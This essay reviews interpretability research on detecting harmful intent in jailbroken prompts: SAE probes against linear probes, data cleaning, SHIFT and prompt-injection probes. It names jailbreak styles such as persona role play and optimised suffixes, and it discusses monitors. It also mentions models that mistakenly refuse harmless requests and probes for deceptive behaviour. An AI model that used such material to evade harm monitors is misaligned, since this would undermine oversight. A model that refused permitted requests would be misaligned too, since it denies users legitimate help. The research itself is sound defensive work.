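Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress mostly by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations at a given level of sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written in late 2025, the team calls this a mistake, because nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. Smith and colleagues, who are on the team, wanted to compare SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task. It had to have an objective score, matter to people outside interpretability, and give SAEs a plausible advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests in jailbreaks that were missing from the training data. Even a narrow loss to linear probes would have encouraged them if the SAE probes worked in a noticeably different way.

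The probes had to detect harmful intent, defined as any request for the model to do or help with something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if its jailbreak got the model to answer.

### Training and test prompts

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For the OOD test, Smith and colleagues used three other sources: harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection; prompts from an over-refusal benchmark, which sound toxic and which models often refuse by mistake; and an internal set of chat data.

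They then disguised harmful prompts with jailbreaks. To make hard negatives, they took a prompt that could itself be harmful and added an instruction that made the whole request harmless, such as asking how many words the text contains.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | An amoral persona; an arrogant genius persona; a character in a television show who acts out instructions; an optimised suffix | An evil persona; a prompt aimed at Google's models, from a well-known jailbreak writer's public repository |
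| Instructions that make the request harmless | Count the words in the text; ignore one numbered item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Smith and colleagues chose these six jailbreaks from a larger set they had tried on the model. They wanted several kinds in both training and testing, although many of the candidates were some form of role play. They put the weaker jailbreaks in the training set to make the OOD test harder. An operator similarly trains on known attacks and then faces stronger ones. They also left out jailbreaks that added too many tokens, because collecting activations for long prompts slowed the work.

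The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model that Kantamneni and colleagues used for most of their tests. Probes worked most reliably at layer 20. Smith and colleagues tried both max pooling and reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Max pooling was generally best, but the single token did about as well. They suspect that the model gathers information about how harmful the whole prompt is at that token, which would leave little for pooling to add. The choice of pooling determined the outcome of several earlier comparisons, but it probably mattered little in this one.

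### Scores on familiar and new prompts

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues were surprised that a linear classifier did so well on something as complex as harmful intent, and they expect that developers could already use such probes as monitors that need little compute.

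Smith and colleagues report in their summary that probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and failed to fit even the training prompts. In their detailed results, however, the best single feature from an SAE fine-tuned on chat data came close to the linear probe in some cases. Both statements can be true if most of the SAEs lacked a feature for harmful intent and a few of the fine-tuned ones had a similar one.

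Smith and colleagues then allowed each probe between 2 and 50 features. In their summary, they report that a probe needed about 20 to fit the training set, but in their detailed results, they report that 5 or more closed most of the gap to the linear probe, with a small gap remaining. The two numbers may reflect different standards of success. If 5 features nearly suffice, harmful intent as these datasets define it is a fairly simple combination of SAE features, but the case for that is weaker if it takes 20.

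The k-sparse SAE probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training sources but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, while dense probes did well on both. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They got similar results whether they chose features by mean difference or by L1 regression, so the mean-difference method's tendency to pick near-duplicates does not seem to explain the failure.

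### Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations

After disappointing first results, Smith and colleagues checked whether the SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user messages, with no conversations in which the model wrote replies. An SAE trained this way might never have learned features that matter mainly in chat, and detecting harmful intent could depend on such features.

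They tried two remedies, training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both improved the probes. Neither was clearly better, so they used fine-tuning because it was easier. Fine-tuned SAEs generally beat the originals, especially when few features were active per token, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues tried several variations on the fine-tuning, but could not distinguish their effects from noise. They started from SAEs for the pretrained model and SAEs for the chat model. They tried starting from an earlier point in training, so that the fine-tuned SAE had the same total number of training steps as the original. They also reset some features at random before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones could not easily adapt to new concepts, and added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning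 data, in some runs several times over.

That last variation resembles an experiment by Bricken and colleagues, who raised the share of biology text in their SAE's training data and saw scores on the synthetic prompts go up. Smith and colleagues saw no clear benefit, which suggests that training an SAE on more of the relevant text does not reliably give it better features for the task. They found the lack of differences curious and thought a larger set of probing data might reveal some.

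### Probing the reconstruction

A sparse probe can fail because it is limited to a few features or because the SAE has lost information the probe needs. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE reconstruction ĥ. This probe has as many weights as one trained on the original activations h and can use any number of features, so any shortfall must come from the difference between ĥ and h. The table gives the drop in score from training the probe on ĥ instead of h.

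| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, which Smith and colleagues report for the linear probe, the OOD score falls from about 0.999 to 0.951 with the original SAE and to 0.960 with the fine-tuned one. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one harmful and one benign prompt, the probe on h would then rank about 1 in the wrong order, and the probe on ĥ about 49 with the original SAE and 40 with the fine-tuned one.

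The loss is too small to matter on prompts from the training sources, but with the original SAE it is about 27 times as large on out-of-distribution prompts. A developer who tested an SAE only on prompts from the training sources would conclude that the reconstruction kept everything relevant to harmful intent.

Fine-tuning closed about half the gap for probes on the features themselves but reduced the out-of-distribution loss by only a fifth. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from features that matched harmful intent more closely, and a smaller part from a more complete reconstruction. This comparison is rough because the "half" is Smith and colleagues' summary of many probes.

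The DeepMind team takes the drop in OOD performance as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is probably right, but the information could also have survived in a weaker form. If the SAE preserves a shortcut better than the harmful-intent signal, a probe trained on the reconstruction ĥ will put more weight on the shortcut. It will still do well on the training sources but fail on the OOD prompts, even though different weights on the same ĥ might have succeeded.

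### Four explanations for the gap

Both kinds of probe classified new prompts from the training sources almost perfectly, so noise in the training sample cannot explain why the sparse probes did worse on the out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect that several are true.

Harmful intent may not reduce to a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. A dense probe could still succeed by adding up small contributions from many concepts. This would be a serious problem for SAEs if they generally fail to isolate the concepts people want to detect, but less serious if harmful intent is simply vague and the labels reflect the values of whoever wrote the labelling rules. Smith and colleagues point out, however, that vague labels are hard to reconcile with the linear probe's success. If the labels were largely a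 matter of taste, a direction fitted to those of HarmBench and Alpaca should not agree so well with labels from other sources. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks also doubts that a perfect SAE would make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones.

Another possibility is that harmful intent is simple but the SAE learned its component concepts imprecisely. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a living-room feature that covered the English phrase but missed the French one. Researchers have documented related defects, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. Fine-tuning also fits this explanation. If a single feature tracks harmful intent better after some training on conversations, an SAE of this kind could have learned a better feature than the original.

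The dictionary may also lack some of the relevant directions, so that the probe would have to approximate them with the available features. The reconstruction test is the best evidence for this. A probe on ĥ can combine any number of features, so the complexity of harmful intent does not explain why that probe did worse than a probe on h.

Finally, the SAE may represent shortcuts as cleanly as the signal. If this were the main problem, removing suspicious features should fix it, but Kantamneni and colleagues recovered little of the lost performance that way. Smith and colleagues had already done something similar by cleaning their training data, and the gap remained, although both methods remove only the shortcuts that somebody notices.

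The explanations have different consequences for SAE research. If SAE features are imprecise or directions are missing, researchers would need better SAEs. If harmful intent is too complex for a few features to capture, better training would not help sparse probes. If shortcuts are the cause, developers would have to choose features more carefully.

Training the sparse probe on half of the OOD prompts and testing it on the other half could narrow down the explanation. A good score would mean that the dictionary contained what the probe needed and that training on HarmBench and Alpaca had led the probe to the wrong features. A poor score would point to the dictionary or to the complexity of the concept. The same experiment on ĥ would show whether the SAE had discarded the information or only weakened it. Smith and colleagues report neither experiment.

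### Was the SAE bound to lose?

A reader of the post objected that the comparison was unfair because an SAE probe could never do better than a linear probe. The reader argued that an SAE loses some information when it encodes an activation, and that its features are nearly linear functions of that activation, so an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions available to a linear probe. If the objection holds, the result has little to do with the quality of these particular SAEs.

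The point about information is correct. An SAE computes its features f(h) from h alone, so they cannot contain anything about the label Y that h lacks. In information theory this is the data processing inequality,

I(f(h); Y) ≤ I(h; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. But the inequality assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, and a linear classifier is far more restricted.

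Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for restricted predictors. For a family V of allowed predictors, the usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss a predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. Processing X can increase the difference between the two. For example, someone with unlimited computing power could get the same information from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reasoning to features of a dataset, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

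Take an invented example in which each activation is a single number. Half the prompts are benign and have h = 0. A quarter are harmful with h = 2, and a quarter are harmful with h = −2. A linear probe on h cannot separate the classes, because any weight that raises the score of one harmful group lowers the score of the other. Its AUROC is 0.5, and the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. Now suppose an SAE has two features:

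f₁ = ReLU(h − 1) and f₂ = ReLU(−h − 1).

| Prompts | h | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, second group | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A linear classifier on the features can use f₁ + f₂, which is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every benign one. Its AUROC is 1.0, and the usable information is one bit. The SAE's reconstruction, ĥ = 2f₁ − 2f₂, equals h exactly, so a linear probe on ĥ would fail just as the probe on h does. The gain therefore comes entirely from reading the features separately.

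The objection is mostly right for a single feature, since a probe on one feature is nearly the same as a linear probe with a fixed direction. But a probe on two or more features can make decisions that no linear probe can, because of the ReLUs.

The objection also doesn't account for the way that limiting the functions a probe can learn can help it on new data. Smith and colleagues had hoped sparse probes would benefit in this way. The set of functions a probe can represent limits how well it can fit the training data, but does not determine which function it will learn or how well that function will work on an unseen jailbreak.

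Non-linear features can affect how well a classifier handles new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic data with known concepts. Only a few concepts were active in each example, and a matrix compressed all the concepts into an activation vector with fewer entries than there were concepts, which is called superposition. The classifier had to tell whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5.

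Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept certain combinations of concepts out of training and used them for the out-of-distribution test. If one concept always occurs with a second in training, a probe can succeed by tracking the second, but it will fail when the first occurs with a third instead. A held-out jailbreak that combines a harmful request with an unfamiliar disguise poses a similar problem, although the study did not cover jailbreaks. The researchers also point out that compression can turn a straight boundary between concepts into a curved one between activations. A linear probe may therefore fit the familiar combinations and still fail on new ones.

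SAEs were compared with a slower method that has no fixed encoder and instead searches, for each example, for the few concepts that best explain the activation. When given the true direction of every concept, this method had an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 0.97 for every number of concepts tested, up to 10,000. When it had to learn the directions from the data, it reached 0.92 against 0.83 for the linear probe on problems with at most 500 concepts, but it fell behind on larger ones.

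SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the slower search, the results hardly improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were badly wrong. At least on synthetic data, this supports Smith and colleagues' second explanation, that SAEs learn the concepts imprecisely.

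On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the model in the jailbreak experiment, the slower method averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, the linear probe 95.6 percent and the SAE 94.6 percent. The SAE beat the linear probe on only one task, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so these scores cannot confirm the OOD results. An SAE probe will not necessarily lose to a linear probe, though. In Smith and colleagues' test, the linear probe's score was nearly perfect, so a non-linear method could hardly improve on it.

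### Limits of the test

The out-of-distribution set contained only two new jailbreaks, each a single published prompt. One of them, the evil persona, was closer to a new example of a familiar style, because it came from the same public collection as the amoral persona in the training set and both work by role play. The results can't be used to estimate transfer to the whole range of jailbreaks, which includes encodings and requests split into innocent-looking parts.

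The linear probe's score of 0.999 also left the SAE probes almost no room to do better, so this test could not have revealed any advantage SAE features may have on styles that are hard for linear probes. The SAE probes' lower score still counts against them, because a much simpler method nearly solved the same test.

It is also unclear what caused the SAE probes' additional errors. Between training and testing, Smith and colleagues changed the sources of the prompts, the jailbreaks and the instructions that make a request harmless, and they report only one score for the whole OOD set. The SAE probes may have given low scores to the new jailbreaks or high scores to harmless prompts from the over-refusal benchmark. Either kind of error lowers the AUROC, but the second would reveal little about jailbreak styles. Smith and colleagues could have separated the two by changing one thing at a time,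 for example by adding the two held-out jailbreaks to new HarmBench prompts and keeping everything else the same.

The DeepMind researchers describe adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts but do not mention adding any to harmless ones. If no harmless prompt had a jailbreak, a probe could have treated elaborate role play as a sign of harm, which would have helped it on the evil-persona prompts regardless of the request. The usual control is to put the same jailbreak around a harmless request and check whether the probe's score stays low. Without that control, the 0.999 result could partly reflect how well the probe detects jailbreaks rather than harmful requests.

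The AUROC also doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on HarmBench and Alpaca would have worked on the OOD prompts. Smith and colleagues say they cannot confidently extrapolate from their result to all OOD settings. They add that the comparison somewhat favours the linear probe, because they used SAE features to clean its training data.

### The decision on SAE research

With these results, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs for the moment. They described the probing results as disheartening but not enough alone to justify the change. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, repeated this in the exchange with Marks and added that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing experiment. He would have been happy with SAE probes that did slightly worse than linear probes, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had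 failed to find the right concepts.

Besides Kantamneni and colleagues' results, the team relied on several other negative findings about SAEs. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the values of related SAE features, but this worked less well than simpler methods. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did poorly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

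Smith and colleagues thought that the positive results mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks. In one, Karvonen and colleagues stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives when labelled data were scarce. But "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should not have such trouble finding useful tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

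The known defects of SAEs also influenced the decision. Nanda listed feature absorption, missing features, and features with low sensitivity, which often fail to activate when their concept is present. Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers had probably put too much effort into SAEs, but they did not conclude that everyone should stop working on them. They wanted researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more time finding out which defects hold SAEs back on practical tasks.

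In late 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that the prediction that sparse SAE probes would generalise better out of distribution "by and large seems to have been false". The team still valued SAEs for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, but recommended building a dedicated dataset when researchers already know what they want to detect. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues use the same distinction to reconcile the conflicting results on SAEs, arguing that SAEs may be weaker tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. Harmful intent is a known concept with thousands of labelled examples, so on this view a linear probe is the more natural choice.

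The team later released a new collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a surge of research using SAEs to study how models produce complex behaviour. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a pretrained model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. Smith and colleagues had recommended this training method after their jailbreak experiment.

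## The dispute over data cleaning, spring 2025

SAEs did have one success in the jailbreak experiment, in data cleaning. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find flaws in their training data, then repaired the data before training the probes they compared. The linear probe's near-perfect score on unseen jailbreaks was therefore achieved partly with an SAE's help. In spring 2025, researchers argued about how valuable this help was and whether enough work on the data would make it unnecessary.

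### How SAE features exposed the flaws

In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE features that best separated the harmful HarmBench prompts from the harmless Alpaca ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only Alpaca contained questions. They also found formatting differences, such as prompts ending in a bracket, that a probe could use to tell the two datasets apart without detecting harm.

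Their method amounts to five steps:

1. Rank the features by mean difference between the harmful and the harmless prompts.
2. For the features at the top, read the texts on which each is most active to work out what it responds to.
3. Decide whether that has anything to do with harmful intent.
4. If it doesn't, find the difference between the sources and change the data to remove it.
5. Train the probes on the changed data.

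A shortcut can rank high even if it applies to only part of the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of the harmless prompts contain a question mark and none of the harmful ones do. A score based only on whether a prompt lacks a question mark ranks the harmful prompt higher in 40 percent of harmful-harmless pairs and ties in the other 60 percent, so its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.70.

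Brackets are easy to strip, and Smith and colleagues say they normalised the formatting. They don't explain how they dealt with the questions, which are harder to fix. Deleting the question marks would leave the word order intact, and the residual stream would almost certainly still reflect it. Dropping all questions from the harmless set would remove the shortcut, but the probe would then see no questions in training. The most thorough fix is to rewrite some harmful instructions as questions.

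The third step depends on a person's judgement, which may fail on the features that matter for new jailbreak styles. Smith and colleagues had expected harmful intent to involve danger, violence and cues that only accompany harm, such as language typical of jailbreaks. A person reading the features could easily approve one that responds to the wording of a familiar jailbreak. Such a feature helps on the styles in the training data but might be useless on others.

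A developer can use an SAE from a different model than the one they want to protect, because the flaws are in the data. Smith and colleagues suggest inspecting a dataset with a model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before training a probe on a larger model. The developer could then find flaws in the data without running an SAE in the detector.

### What the cleaning did to the comparison

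Smith and colleagues think the cleaning slightly favours linear probes, though they say it benefited both kinds. Whether the cleaning makes the comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is for. A developer who has an SAE can use it to clean the data and then train either kind of probe, and the linear probe did better under those conditions. Without an SAE, a developer might have trained a linear probe on the flawed data, so the difference between the linear probe's scores before and after cleaning would measure how useful the SAE was for inspecting data.

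The post gives no scores from before the cleaning, so the size of this effect is a guess. It could have been large. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, the model classified by language. The paper concludes that language is in some sense a stronger feature than code. By the same reasoning, question marks would do the most damage if Gemma 2 represented them more strongly than harmful intent. But the damage may have been small, because the linear probe's near-perfect score after cleaning suggests that harmful intent is a strong feature too, and the question shortcut applied only to the harmless prompts that were questions.

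Cleaning the data may not have helped the linear probe more than the sparse ones. Sparse probes were expected to ignore shortcuts in the data, so removing some of those shortcuts would favour the linear probe. However, the ranking by mean difference that exposed the question-mark feature would probably also have selected it for a sparse probe trained on the flawed data. Training both kinds of probe on both versions of the data and testing all four on the held-out jailbreaks would show which kind gained more.

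Smith and colleagues are also unsure whether they needed an SAE to find the flaws. In their summary, they say they could plausibly have found them without one, given more time. Later in the post, they doubt they would have noticed the questions using linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts by hand. They then note that Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw by scoring ordinary text with a linear probe. Counting the characters in each class would have exposed both the question marks and the brackets, but someone would first have had to suspect punctuation. The feature ranking revealed the pattern without anyone having to suspect it.

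### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

The argument about the results began on X, and Marks copied it into the comments under the post. Nanda explained there that people had hoped SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely into interpretable concepts. He said the team had tested the last two hopes, and he still thought SAEs were promising for discovering unknown things.

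Marks thought the probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He argued that this hypothesis could be false even with a perfect SAE, and he found the conceptual arguments for it somewhat weak. He was glad the team had run the experiment, but he saw the result as a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

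He proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the features and either picks the ones the classifier may use or removes the ones it may not. A sparsity penalty selects features by how well they predict the training labels, whereas a person can reject a feature that predicts them perfectly but has nothing to do with the task.

Nanda replied to Marks that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He said that if linear probes work on this task and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs, whether the SAEs are flawed or harmful intent isn't a real concept inside the model. He agreed that the team could have chosen much better tasks and asked for suggestions.

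They also differed over which methods count as interpretability. Marks did not count a linear probe if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By that standard, the linear probe's win suggests the task needed no interpretability, which counts against the whole field and not just SAEs. He was more willing to count a linear probe that researchers use to find shortcuts, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. In that case, some of the credit goes to another interpretability method instead of SAEs. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. He still thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort put into them.

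Marks was right that limiting a probe to a few features is a different test from having a person choose them. In the closest experiments, Smith and colleagues cleaned the data, and Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model select the features. The results were not encouraging, but neither team had a person review all the important features of a jailbreak detector, so Marks's proposal remained untested on this task.

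### SHIFT and the missing labels

Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more value in cases where no available data can isolate what a developer wants to detect or remove. For example, a model may have learned to give correct answers, or to give whatever answers its human judges consider correct. These answers are the same on questions the judges can answer reliably, so developers can't use labelled examples of such questions to tell which behavior the model learned.

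A commenter did not expect this problem to come up in practice if developers put significant effort into creating the data, since interpretability would presumably require significant effort too.

As an illustration, Marks pointed to Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a method introduced in his earlier paper *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested it on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4 percent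 of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent.

SHIFT starts by measuring how much the classifier relies on each SAE feature. For a training example x with label y, the effect of feature i is

effectᵢ(x) = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y | x).

C(y | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If switching the feature off lowers this probability, the effect is positive. Marks and colleagues used a faster approximation because switching off every feature separately would take too long. Unlike mean difference, which finds features that separate the classes, this measure finds features the classifier uses.

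It gave them 67 features. They read the texts that activated each one most, checked which next words it made the model more likely to predict, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Many of these concerned gender. They then switched off the 55 features inside the language model. If S is the set of rejected features at some point in the model, the activation there becomes

h′ = h − Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ(h) dᵢ.

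This subtracts the rejected features and leaves everything else unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A linear probe on h′ would therefore avoid most of the loss that Smith and colleagues found when they trained a probe on the SAE reconstruction. The probe would still be dense, so SHIFT offers a way to combine the two approaches in a jailbreak detector.

Switching off the 55 features raised profession accuracy from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and then retraining the classifier raised it to 93.1 percent. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0 percent. SHIFT used no gender labels or additional biographies, only general text for interpreting the features. Marks and colleagues also tried using the balanced set's gender labels to choose 55 features. Overall accuracy was the same as when they chose features by judgement, but accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four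 groups was 62.9 percent instead of 76.0.

### Deleting the words instead

SHIFT soon lost much of its apparent advantage to a far simpler method. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a linear probe trained on the biographies after pronouns, possessives and gendered titles were deleted. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7 percent, slightly above SHIFT with retraining.

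The same author also tested which of the 55 rejected features SHIFT needed. Ten came from an SAE placed immediately after the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Switching off those 10 alone worked better than switching off the other 45, particularly for the worst-served group, so SHIFT had mostly been removing individual words.

| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst-served group (%) |
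|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, all 55 features off | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, 10 embedding features off | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| SHIFT, 45 other features off | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT, 55 off, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5 | not reported |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The match depends on the layer. Word deletion reached only 86.5 percent at layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used. The post gives no reason for preferring layer 1. If its author picked layer 1 because it scored well on the balanced set, the choice used labels that the task is supposed to withhold. Still, a probe trained directly on another model's embeddings reached 92.7 percent after the gendered words were removed, so the task hardly needs a language model's later layers.

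Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He maintained that word deletion did not undermine the conceptual argument. A commenter on the word-deletion post added that SHIFT might succeed only where it amounts to deleting words. But unlike word deletion, which works only on a known shortcut, SHIFT can reveal one nobody has noticed.

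Other researchers kept using the method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had already replaced the human reader with a language model and found that removing features improved biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma 2 2B. Researchers also still used Bias in Bios as a test after the criticism, for example in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

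The brackets and question marks that Smith and colleagues identified as shortcuts resemble the gendered words, because a developer can see them in the text and edit them. SHIFT would be more useful against a shortcut with no particular word to delete, such as the general manner of a role play. But the commenter's doubt applies here, because a developer can put the same role play around harmless requests and label those prompts harmless, so that the role play no longer predicts the label. A developer can easily make such data for any jailbreak style that someone has collected, but not for an uncollected style, where a person using SHIFT would have no examples to work from either.

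### Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers have since measured the effect of extra work on the data, often for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads while working for someone else, such as a tool's output. *BASIS* (2026) sorted injections aimed at the open model Qwen3-8B into six types and trained probes on either a single type or a mixture of all six.

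The AUROC was perfect in every case, even when the probe was trained on only one type of attack. Training on the mixture improved only the calibration, meaning how well the probe's predicted probabilities match the outcomes. Probes tested on a type absent from their training data typically had a log loss between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.69 for a probe that gives every example a probability of one half. Because the AUROC was already perfect, these attacks were too easy to show whether variety in the training data helps a probe rank harder ones.

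*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) used a stricter measure, scoring probes on how well they distinguished a real attack from a matching moment in a conversation without the attack. A probe that merely recognises the kind of conversation in which attacks occur would fail this test. Training on three applications instead of two raised the AUROC on a new application by at most 0.04, which did not close the gap.

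They also tried adding the clean twins to the training data. As a control, they added the same number of clean moments from other positions, to separate the benefit of matching from the benefit of more data. A developer could use the same control for jailbreaks by adding harmless requests in the same role play as the jailbreaks to one training set and an equal number of ordinary harmless requests to another.

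Collecting more jailbreaks as they appear does not guarantee transfer to new styles. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a continually retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack it had not seen, using 1,600 prompts of one kind and 1,200 of the other. A separate monitor, which tries to isolate the adversarial part of a prompt, detected four times as many of these attacks as the retrained detector.

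None of these results shows whether SAE probes or linear probes gain more from better data, though Kantamneni and colleagues did test both with some labels flipped at random. Smith and colleagues read the results as giving sparse probes an advantage when labels are highly corrupted, but Kantamneni and colleagues report no meaningful improvement at any noise level. Random flips also differ from the flaws in the DeepMind data, because more data from the same sources would average out the flips but reinforce the question-mark shortcut.

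Real labelling errors probably lie somewhere in between, since some kinds of prompt are harder to label than others. Kramár and colleagues suspect that such errors lower some scores in their tests on cyberattack requests. Kantamneni and colleagues used the grammar dataset's corrected labels only for testing. Retraining each kind of probe on them would have shown directly how much it gained from the cleaning.

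## Intent, refusal and attack success as targets, 2024 to 2025

Jailbreak probes may be trained to predict whether the user is asking for something harmful (intent), whether the model will refuse, or whether the attack will succeed. Two studies with different targets can therefore give the same prompt opposite labels without either making a labelling error. Two studies from this period seem to contradict the near-perfect linear probe result of Smith and colleagues, but neither used intent as its target.

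### Three labels for one prompt

Intent depends only on the prompt, while refusal also depends on the model. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that attack success depends on the target model, how it picks its output tokens, and who judges the answer.

| Prompt and reply | Intent | Refusal | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | Harmful | Refused | None |
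| Jailbreak, refused | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
| Jailbreak, answered in full | Harmful | Not refused | Succeeded |
| Jailbreak, useless reply | Harmful | Not refused | Failed |
| Harmless request, answered | Harmless | Not refused | None |
| Harmless request, refused by mistake | Harmless | Refused | None |

The useless replies make it harder to label attacks as successful or failed. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) altered a model's activations to stop it refusing. The model sometimes repeated one word over and over, or answered a request about an illegal business with general business advice. A program that searches replies for refusal phrases would count both as successful attacks. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, also often flagged the nonsense as unsafe. Yeo and colleagues therefore used a classifier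 from HarmBench that checks whether the reply fulfills the request.

On plain requests, harmful intent and refusal nearly coincide, because a well-trained chat model refuses the harmful requests and answers the rest. A probe trained only on plain requests could learn either, and its training score would not show which, as in the invented question-mark example. A successful jailbreak separates the two, because the prompt is harmful in intent but the model responds as it would to a harmless one. Smith and colleagues labelled such prompts harmful.

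### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

The distinction would matter less if language models represented harmfulness and refusal as one thing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in three open chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input. The only tokens between them are the formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's.

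At each position they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored the misbehaving cases by which average they were closer to:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and μ is the average of a group. A positive s means the prompt is grouped with the refused harmful requests.

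At the last token of the instruction, requests clustered by intent. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly clustered with the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused clustered with the other harmless ones. At the last token of the input, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so the accepted harmful requests joined the harmless ones and the wrongly refused harmless requests joined the harmful ones.

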